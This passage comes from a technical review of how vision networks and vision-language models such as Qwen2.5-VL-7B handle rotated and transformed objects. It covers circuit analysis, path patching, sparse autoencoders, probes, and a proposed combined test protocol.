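R = ReLU(r − l)  
U = L + R,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A left-facing head with l = 5 and r = 1 gives L = 4, R = 0 and U = 4. Mirroring the picture swaps l and r, so L and R also swap, but U is still 4. The pair (L, R) is equivariant and U is invariant. The network has lost the direction at U, but a later layer with access to L and R could still report it.

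A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts might match both directions equally, with l = r = 3, and the mutual inhibition would then make U zero. Olah and colleagues were surprised by this, because the network could have gained the same tolerance more simply by ignoring where the parts of the head are.

The weights show directly how these neurons are connected, but evidence from removal experiments is missing. *Zoom In* describes a plan to test its account by editing the weights but does not report the result. It also mentions more direct routes from the parts of a head to the later detectors, so the two pathways may account for only some of the invariance. *Curve Circuits* (2021) provides a stronger check for a simpler feature. It works out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then tests hand-built artificial neurons that use the same method. These responded much like the originals across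 a range of curvatures and orientations.

Dog heads are also an unusually easy case. Because a dog's head is roughly symmetrical, turning it from one profile to the other looks much like mirroring the photograph. The front and back of a mug with a logo are not related in this way. A union can cover both only if the network has learned a detector for each, so it gives no tolerance to views that lack a detector.

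Many detectors in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe ten curve detectors at different orientations. As a curve turns, one detector stops responding and the next one starts. Circle detectors combine curves at all orientations, which makes them invariant to rotation. Rotated copies are common in the early layers, but mirrored pairs are more prominent in the middle layers. This fits Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that the later layers of AlexNet tolerate mirroring much better than a 90° turn.

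Copies of a feature detector at different scales usually lie in different layers. For example, early layers detect small circles and late layers detect large ones. A unit that responded to a mug of any size might therefore have to combine signals from several layers.

Tracing such circuits by hand is slow. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) automates this in image classifiers by repeatedly checking which neurons depend on one another and respond to related content. Running a method like this on an upright and an upside-down picture of the same mug could show whether the circuits for the two pictures merge, and at which layer.

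### Turns that the model only reads about

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* analyses attention heads in VLMs, but its task uses text descriptions instead of images, so it does not test recognition of pictured objects. For example, a viewer faces a plate, turns right by 90° and sees a clock, then turns left by 90°. The model has to name what the viewer now sees, which is the plate. If the viewer has not faced the final direction before, the correct answer is "unknown". The test contains 19,591 such descriptions, each with two to five turns. People correctly answered all the ones they were given, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7%.

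Linear probes trained on the hidden state after each turn recovered the turn's direction and size with over 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because the text states both. The probes were less accurate at recovering the direction the viewer now faces, which requires adding up the turns. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy rose until about layer 20 and then fell.

The researchers used path patching to find out which heads affect the answer. They switched the direction of the last turn between left and right, recorded each head's output for this corrupted description, and then inserted one head's corrupted output into the clean run. Unlike ordinary activation patching, path patching holds the components outside the chosen path at their clean values, so it measures only the effect that passes along that path, which here led from one head to the logits.

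The score was the normalised effect used in activation patching, but with the clean and corrupted runs swapped, so a score of 1 means that a single head moved the logit difference fully to its corrupted value. A left turn and a right turn of the same size have the same result at 0°, 180° and 360°, so only descriptions that end with a 90° or 270° turn can contribute to this comparison.

Only a small fraction of the heads had a sizeable effect, and most of those were in layers 21 to 28, the last quarter of the model. Heads in the early layers had almost none. The method may explain part of this pattern. An early head often affects the answer by changing what later heads do, but freezing the later heads blocks that effect, so an early head with a low score may still be important.

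Switching off the heads with the largest effects greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number of random heads hardly changed it. Among the important heads, head 1 in layer 22 attends to all the candidate answers, and heads in layers 23 and 26 attend mainly to the answer the model chooses. Another head, in layer 27, attends strongly to the word "unknown". Switching it off reduced the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%.

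The removal tests show that these heads matter, but the connections between them are less certain. The researchers propose that the head in layer 22 passes candidates to the later heads, which then choose among them. But they patched paths from heads to the logits, not from one head to another. They also conclude that the model fails to link its orientation with the object seen there. Since the probes never recovered that orientation very accurately, some errors may arise earlier, when the model adds up the turns.

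Finally, the researchers fine-tuned either the 32 most important heads or the whole model on new descriptions. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Part trained | Described turns | Viewpoint questions from SPINBENCH | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 44.8 | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| 32 heads | 78.7 | 48.4 | 60.3 | 48.4 |
| Whole model | 96.3 | 47.3 | 55.6 | 35.8 |

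Training less than 1% of the parameters produced more than 60% of the gain on described turns and did little damage to other skills. But the researchers report no run in which they trained 32 random heads, so training any 32 heads could have produced a similar gain. The SPINBENCH questions include pictures, and the improvement of 3.6 points suggests that training on text transfers slightly to visual tasks, but it does not show that the 32 heads support invariance.

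### Heads that carry a count from image to answer

*Counting Circuits* applies circuit analysis to images. The researchers made 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of black dots, such as three and five, but otherwise the same layout. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both pictures in each pair, copied activations from one run into the other, and recorded how often the answer switched to the other number.

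Copying the image tokens had a strong effect before layer 15. From layer 15 onwards that effect dropped sharply, while the effect of copying the last prompt token rose and peaked at layer 23. The information about the count thus moves from the image tokens to the answer position mainly in layers 15 to 22. This roughly agrees with the transition Alghisi and colleagues found in their fine-tuned version of the model.

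Patching one head at a time identified 43 of the 784 heads, or 5.5%, as important. To interpret individual heads, the researchers developed a method called HeadLens. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so they could isolate a single contribution:

oᵢ = hᵢWᵢ,

where hᵢ is the output of head i and Wᵢ is the part of the layer's output matrix that belongs to that head. HeadLens applies a learned linear map to oᵢ, as a stand-in for the remaining layers, then uses the model's output matrix to find the words that the result favors.

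In layers 18 to 24, the researchers found "routing heads", which attend to the image and favor number words. Later aggregation heads also favor number words but attend little to the image, and probably use information that earlier heads have moved. Heads in layer 1 favor words for colors and shapes, but these words are harder to trust because the linear map has to approximate nearly the whole language model.

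This analysis identifies important components and suggests what they do, but it does not map all the connections between them. The researchers consider mapping the complete circuit intractable because the model is so large and contains backup heads. They also used their findings to improve counting by training the model on 8,000 simple images while directing the attention of selected heads towards the objects. Accuracy on realistic images rose from 73.5% to 84.8%. Fine-tuning without directing the heads' attention reached 79.8%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on identifying the right heads.

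A similar experiment could look for a union over cases in a VLM. Some heads might write "mug" into the residual stream when the mug is upright, and others when it is inverted. Later layers could use the sum regardless of which heads supplied it. Switching off either group should then impair naming only for mugs in that group's orientation. If a single group handled both orientations, switching it off should impair naming for both.

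### Following one feature across views

Individual neurons are often poor units for this kind of analysis. InceptionV1 has one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures by rewriting an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, the feature activations f and the reconstruction x̂ are

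f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)  
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training minimises the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty on the size of f. The penalty keeps most features at zero for each image patch.

Stevens and colleagues trained one autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 11 of a CLIP encoder, and others on DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to crashes and accidents in both photographs and cartoons. The closest DINOv2 feature did not respond reliably to all of them. The CLIP feature is therefore fairly invariant to visual style, but this does not show that it would still respond after a rotation or a change of size.

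The same method can test whether a feature affects the output. The researchers encode x, keep the reconstruction error, change one feature, decode the result and add the error back. Since decoding is linear, setting feature i to zero amounts to

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is that feature's column in W_dec. Everything else in the vector stays as it was. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Most of their evidence consists of individual examples like this one.

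To test a feature for invariance, researchers could record its activation for a mug at several angles and sizes. They would need to take the maximum or sum over all patches, because rotating the image moves the mug to different patches. They should also check that the feature stays inactive for staplers. Then they could remove the feature from the model's activations for each view, run the rest of the VLM and measure the logit difference between "mug" and "stapler".

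Suppose this difference starts at 4.0 for the upright mug and 3.0 for the inverted one. Three invented features show why both steps are necessary:

| Feature | Activation: upright / inverted | Logit difference after removal: upright / inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Identity used in both views | 6 / 5 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Upright mugs only | 6 / 0 | 1.2 / 3.0 |
| Stable but unused | 6 / 5 | 4.0 / 3.0 |

Tracking alone cannot distinguish the identity feature from the unused one. Removing other features with similar activations would control for general disruption. As with patching, an unchanged answer could mean the model has a backup, here either in other features or in the reconstruction error that the procedure adds back.

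### Features designed around rotation

An ordinary autoencoder treats each activation vector separately, so researchers have to work out afterwards which features are rotated versions of each other. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, introduces a method that learns these relations during training. It takes the activations for an untransformed image and predicts the activations for all its transformed copies:

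predicted activations = W_d ReLU(W_e a(I) + b_e) + b_d.

Here a(I) is the activation vector at one location in image I. Gorton used 16 rotations, spaced 22.5° apart, and a mirrored version of each, so the prediction is 32 concatenated vectors. The target for each copy comes from the location where the original point ends up, which avoids the misalignment that complicates patching between rotated images.

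Each learned feature then has 32 blocks of weights, one for each transformation. If all the blocks are the same, the feature is invariant. If they differ but match again after a certain rotation, the feature has that rotational symmetry. Gorton applied the method to the layer of InceptionV1 that contains the curve detectors. The blocks of curve features matched only after a full turn, while those of a line feature matched after 180°, as their shapes would suggest. The method also grouped features into families more clearly than an ordinary autoencoder did. These are early visual features rather than objects, and Gorton did not remove any of them to test their effect on the network's outputs.

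Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, divide the work differently. They assume that a rotation leaves the strength of each feature unchanged and transforms all the feature directions in the same way:

a(gI) = Σᵢ zᵢ(I) M(g)dᵢ.

Here g is the rotation, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and M(g) is a matrix that depends only on the rotation. The autoencoder is trained to give the same feature strengths for every orientation, and the matrix is learned from the network's activations in a separate step.

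The learned matrix is the more informative part for locating invariance. The table shows how well it predicts activations after quarter-turns, compared with assuming no change; a score of 1 would be a perfect prediction. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of the "no change" error that the matrix removes.

| Network and images | No change | Learned matrix | Error removed |
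|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The small network's activations change a lot, but very regularly, so it is strongly equivariant. The transformer's activations for shapes hardly change, and the matrix accounts for most of that small change. As with raw cosine similarity, a large component shared by all images could inflate these scores unless the calculation removes it. Galaxies and blood cells have no normal upright position, so the last two results may not carry over to mugs.

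Probes identified shapes, galaxy types and blood cells more accurately from the new autoencoders' features than from ordinary autoencoders' features, often even when the ordinary autoencoders reconstructed the activations better. Good reconstruction alone therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found useful features.

However, the autoencoder was trained to make these features invariant, and its two-layer encoder can produce some of that invariance itself, so their invariance is not evidence that the original network is invariant. Testing the network would require tracking features learned without this objective, or removing the invariant features and checking whether the network's answers change at every orientation.

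### Would another autoencoder find the same feature?

A more general objection is that different sets of features can explain the same activations equally well. Erdogan and Lucic point out that two autoencoders trained on the same data may therefore give different accounts of a network. They argue that rotation makes the problem worse, because an autoencoder may learn either a separate feature for each orientation or mixtures that match no real feature.

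The number of features an autoencoder learns can determine whether one of them is invariant. Suppose a layer represents an upright mug as m + u and an inverted mug as m + d, where m, u and d are orthogonal unit vectors. One autoencoder might reconstruct these activations perfectly with three features, m, u and d, of which m is an invariant "mug" feature. Another might do so with two, m + u and m + d, which represent upright and inverted mugs separately.

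The usual penalty on an autoencoder's feature activations favors having one feature for each combination of object and orientation over having separate object and orientation features. Combined features need only one active feature per picture instead of two, and after scaling the features to length 1, the penalty is √2 instead of 2. But for 100 kinds of object in two orientations, the autoencoder needs 200 combined features or only 102 separate ones. A small autoencoder may therefore find an invariant feature that a larger one splits in two, even though the network is the same.

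One response is to restrict which features an autoencoder can learn. Archetypal autoencoders build each feature as a weighted average of real activation vectors, which rules out directions far from the data. In Erdogan and Lucic's probing tests, these features still did worse than features designed around rotation. Building rotational symmetry into the autoencoder restricts the features further, but it assumes part of what a test of invariance is meant to establish.

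A feature does not have to be unique to have a real effect. If removing one direction stops a VLM from naming a mug, whatever its angle, that is a fact about the VLM, even if a second autoencoder would describe the direction as a combination of several features. Failing to find an invariant feature is much weaker evidence that the VLM lacks one, because the autoencoder may have split it into several features.

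Researchers can check whether a result depends on the particular autoencoder by training several with different random starting points and sizes, then repeating the test on each. Erdogan and Lucic averaged their results over three random starts. This shows that the probing scores are fairly stable, but not that the same features appear each time. When a larger autoencoder splits "mug" into upright and inverted features, researchers could remove both together, or only the direction they share, to test whether the invariant part was there all along.

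## One model under different tests: Qwen2.5-VL-7B

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from early 2025, appears in more of these studies than any other VLM. Its results show how much a conclusion about rotation depends on the test. The table gives OR-Bench's probe scores for rotation size as percentages correct, so they can be compared with the accuracy of the model's own answers.

| Source | Task | Part examined | Headline number | What the result supports |
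|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Name the object in an upright and a rotated photograph | Answers | 100% | The model can name the object from at least one of the pictures |
| Qiu and colleagues | Judge whether one photograph is a rotation of the other | Answers | 18.8% of matching pairs accepted | Some information about the match reaches the answer |
| Qiu and colleagues | Judge whether identical photographs match | Answers | 7% accepted | Rotation isn't the only cause of rejections |
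| Qiu and colleagues | Compare a character with its rotated copy | Averaged visual tokens | Similarity high up to about 30° | Small turns move the vector little |
| Qiu and colleagues | Choose among nine angles for unseen scripts | Averaged visual tokens | 83.3% (chance 11.1%) | Different characters' vectors change in similar ways |
| Qiu and colleagues | Match rotated sketches after training on descriptions | Answers, with the encoder frozen | 81.5% of matching pairs accepted, up from 12.7% | The encoder's output was sufficient for most matches |
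| Gopinath and colleagues | Predict the angle of a familiar scene | All the encoder's patch vectors | Mean error of 1.0° to 2.9° | The encoder isn't perfectly invariant |
| Wang and colleagues | Judge whether a turn in depth is small, medium or large | Answers | 41.6% (chance 33.3%) | The model hardly distinguishes sizes of turn |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | Encoder, layer 8 | 52% | The encoder carries some information about the size |
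| Wang and colleagues | The same | Last hidden state | 54% | Some of this information reaches the last layer |
| *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* | Work out what a viewer sees after turns described in text | Attention heads | 48.7% correct | A few late heads matter for described turns, which involve no pictures |

### High similarity beside a readable angle

Qiu and colleagues measured similarity and trained their angle probe on the same kind of averaged vector. The two results are compatible, because even a high cosine similarity leaves room for sizeable differences. For two vectors of length 1,

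|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 differ by a vector of length 0.32. A probe can give most of its weight to the few directions in which that difference varies with the angle.

The conflict therefore comes from comparing two different measurements, and nothing in it points to a loss inside the model.

### Accurate regression beside poor angle answers

On the dog photograph, Gopinath and colleagues' regressors had a mean error of 1.3°. The model usually answered "90°", and most of its other answers were "10", "180" or "10–15". If the pictures cover 0° to 179° in 1° steps, answering "90°" every time gives a mean error of 45°.

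Most of this gap probably arises because the regressors were trained on pictures of the same dog at nearby angles, which made the test easier. Gopinath and colleagues also found that the regressors' errors were roughly normally distributed, which they take as a sign that the information should be easy to use. But each test set contained only 36 pictures, too few to detect moderate departures from normality.

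The model's preference for a few familiar angles, which persisted in OR-Bench even without the images, adds to the gap.

The gap between the probe's scores and the models' answers is much smaller with a stricter probe. OR-Bench tested its probe on objects the probe had not seen, and its predictions of exact angles from the last hidden state scored close to the models' answers. However, OR-Bench rotates objects in depth, so the smaller gap could come from the different images rather than the stricter probe. Qiu and colleagues' angle probe is a strict test of flat rotation when applied to unseen scripts, but they asked the model only whether the characters matched. A fair comparison would ask the model the same nine-way question as the probe.

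Even strict probes disagree about how much information the model leaves unused. These are the adjusted scores (chance is 0) that Wang and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using their two sets of probes on the last hidden state:

| Question | Model's answers | Probe trained on OR-Bench | Probe trained on ALOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, medium or large? | 12.3 | 31.5 | 16.0 |
| Less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 6.2 | 9.9 | 21.0 |

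With the probe trained on OR-Bench, the model's unused information about the size of the turn amounts to 19.2 points, compared with 3.7 with the other probe. For the 90° question, the figures are 3.7 and 14.8 respectively, so neither training set is consistently better. The score of 16.0 is also just below the 16.7 that recognising identical photographs alone would give. The evidence that this model has a usable code for the size of a turn therefore depends on the OR-Bench probe.

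### Has the model lost the angle?

On the 90° question, Wang and colleagues report adjusted probe scores of 29.2 at layer 8 of the encoder, 31.0 at layer 16 and 13.9 at the last layer. The probe trained on OR-Bench scores 9.9 on the last hidden state. Together, these scores seem at first to show a real loss, with a steady decline from the middle of the encoder to the answer.

But the probe trained on ALOI scored 21.0 on that last hidden state, so the 9.9 was an underestimate. The language model gets its information about the photographs only from the encoder's output, so that output must have contained the relevant information too. The difference between 21.0 and 13.9 is only about 12 of the 243 pairs, too few to show that the angle becomes easier to read in the language model. Still, these results don't show a loss between the encoder and the answer.

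The drop from 31.0 to 13.9 inside the encoder is larger, at about 28 pairs. The later layers may lose detail, or they may store it in a form that does not survive averaging the patches and subtracting the two vectors. A probe that receives the individual patches could help distinguish these explanations.

Parsing errors probably don't explain the gap between probes and answers. Wang and colleagues found that the option with the highest logit matched the one in the written reply in every case they examined.

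### Good naming beside poor matching

The gap between naming and matching photographs comes partly from the tasks, since the model could name the object from the upright picture alone.

Answer bias also contributes. On printed letters, the model's accuracy was 51.1% (95% confidence interval 47.8% to 54.2%), so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from guessing. But the model answered "Yes" to 10 of the 468 matching pairs and to none of the non-matching ones. If those answers were unrelated to whether the letters matched, all ten would fall on matching pairs about one time in a thousand, though this figure is approximate because several pairs share a letter. On Omniglot, which had many more pairs, the model answered "Yes" to 1.98% of the matching pairs and 0.54% of the others. So even on characters, its few "Yes" answers carry some information about whether the pair matches.

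The choice of angles matters too. Besides the main test on photographs and artwork, Qiu and colleagues ran a version with turns of 10° to 90°, which left white corners around the picture. These are the percentages of matching pairs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted:

| Images | 90°, 180° and 270° | 10° to 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 18.8 | 14.8 |
| Paintings | 0.5 | 9.4 |
| Cartoons | 2.8 | 10.5 |
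| Sketches | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Photographs' lead over paintings shrinks from 18 points to 5. Smaller turns may be easier to recognise, or the white corners may reveal that the picture was rotated. Either way, the model's apparent reliance on realistic images depends partly on the angles tested.

The model rejected identical photographs and improved when only its language model was trained, which indicates that some of the failure arises inside the model, after the encoder.

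### Access, cost and scope

| Method | Access required | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Permission to send images and prompts | One query per question | It can't locate the cause of an error |
| Similarity or linear probe | The model's activations | One run per image, plus training the probe | The model may not use what the probe finds |
| Activation patching | The ability to replace activations during a run | One run per location and pair | The results may hold only for the images and question tested |

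Behavioural tests are the only option for closed models, and they measure what users encounter. They can be expensive, because they may need many queries. Testing rotation on Omniglot takes about 29,000 queries per model to cover 1,623 characters, nine angles and two kinds of pair. Qiu and colleagues used a single example of each character because of the fees for closed models.

Probes usually take less compute because researchers can store the activations and reuse them. Wang and colleagues trained RotationCue's decoder, which is more complex than a linear probe, in 0.23 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Fine-tuning the language side of Qwen3-VL-8B took about 42 hours of processor time.

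Patching takes more runs as the search becomes finer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's language model has 28 layers with 28 heads each. Replacing the last token's activation one layer at a time takes 28 patched runs per pair, while testing every head separately takes 784. For 100 pairs, that is 2,800 runs by layer or 78,400 by head.

Most mechanistic studies use small open models, and their findings may not apply to the models people use most. GPT-5.2 accepted 99% of the rotated photographs that Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly rejected, so the cause of the smaller model's errors may be absent from GPT-5.2. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with about ten times as many parameters as the 7B model, accepted only 4.8% of matching printed letters and 18.5% of matching Omniglot characters.

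### Do internal measures predict behaviour?

If a probe or similarity score reliably predicted which models tolerate rotation, developers could use it in place of many behavioural tests. The studies in the first table don't establish this. Wang and colleagues come closest, because they give probe scores and answers for three models on the same question. These are the adjusted scores for the size of the turn:

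| Model | Encoder probe, layer 8 | Last-state probe, trained on OR-Bench | Last-state probe, trained on ALOI | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.8 | 28.4 to 30.3 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 38.9 | 15.4 | 21.0 | −1.9 |

The encoder probe ranks the models in the opposite order to their answers. The last-state probe trained on OR-Bench ranks them in the same order as their answers, but the probe trained on ALOI, which uses the same state, scores lowest on the model with the best answers. Measurements closer to the answer are therefore not consistently better predictors.

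With only three models, any given ranking has a one-in-six chance of arising at random. The two Qwen models' results differ by about two questions out of 243, so their order means little. The task is to report a rotation, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether the probes predict how well models name or match rotated objects.

The SERGE results don't settle the question either. The angle probe scored 83.3% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's averaged tokens and 78.3% on SigLIP, the encoder in Idefics2. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.7% at matching rotated characters, and Idefics2 scored 53.6%, though its figure covers only six scripts. Both scores are near chance, but the models have opposite answer biases.

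*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* does report a positive relationship, but for turns described in text. Its probes recovered the viewer's direction better from VLMs than from language-only models, and the VLMs generally answered better. The probes covered six models, each with at most 8 billion parameters. Among the larger models tested, a language-only model can answer better than a VLM, as when Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 59.8%.

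Mohan and colleagues compared six stand-alone image encoders and found that those in which orientation became less prominent early tended to match landmarks better. This result is more promising, but the comparison didn't test a language model's answers. A proper test would need a dozen or more open VLMs, the same probe for each, and a behavioural score that doesn't depend on the model's preference for "Yes" or "No".

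### A combined test

The following protocol runs all three kinds of test on the same images. It is a proposal, and it uses matching as the example.

1. **Prepare the images.** Photograph 20 mugs and 20 staplers from all sides on a turntable. Add flat rotations and smaller copies on the same canvas and background, so that the number of visual tokens stays constant. Include only pairs of views that people can match. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* similarly keeps the number of text tokens constant by reversing only the last turn, which also avoids contradicting anything the viewer sees later in the description.

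2. **Test the answers.** Show an upright mug beside another view of it, or beside a different mug in that other view. Include identical pairs as a control. Record the answer and s, the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", and compute

   A = probability that s is higher for a random matching pair than for a random non-matching pair.

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike accuracy, A doesn't change if the model's tendency to say "Yes" drops by the same amount for every pair. Naming needs a separate test that shows the transformed picture on its own.

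3. **Train a probe on some views and test it on others.** For changes of viewpoint, train an identity probe on views within 45° of the front and test it on the sides and back. For flat rotation, leave out a similar range of angles. Run the probe on the encoder, the connector and several layers of the language model, with raw pixels and an untrained encoder as controls.

4. **Patch the activations.** For pairs that the model matches correctly, swap in activations from another view of the second mug, then from a different mug. For pairs that it wrongly rejects, copy in activations from a run with two upright pictures. In a further test, change only the part of the activation that the identity probe reads. Start with the last token, which needs no alignment between views.

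The most informative combinations would be:

| Answers | Probe on unseen views | Patching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Succeeds from the encoder onwards | Another view preserves the answer and another mug changes it, even in the visual tokens | The encoder produces an invariant identity code, and the model uses it |
| Correct | Succeeds only in the language model | The same pattern appears only in the language model's later layers | The invariance arises in the language model |
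| Correct | Fails everywhere | Another view changes the answer almost as often as another mug | The model handles each view separately, or the swaps disrupt it |
| Correct | Succeeds | Another mug doesn't change the answer | The model doesn't use the information there, or has a backup |
| Mostly "No", but A is high | Any result | No patch needed, because a lower cutoff corrects most answers | Answer bias |
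| Wrong, and A is near 0.5 | Succeeds at the encoder | Changing the part that the probe reads has no effect | The information is present, but the language model doesn't use it |
| Wrong, and A is near 0.5 | Fails at the encoder | Upright activations from inside the encoder repair the answer | The encoder doesn't give both views a common identity code, or the code is too complex for the probe |

Each transformation needs its own row of results, since a model might have an invariant code for upside-down mugs but not for mugs seen from behind. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on flat rotations of sketches, the fine-tuning experiment already suggests that an encoder failure is unlikely for most pairs. Computing A from the original model's logits would therefore be an easy way to distinguish answer bias from a failure in the language model.
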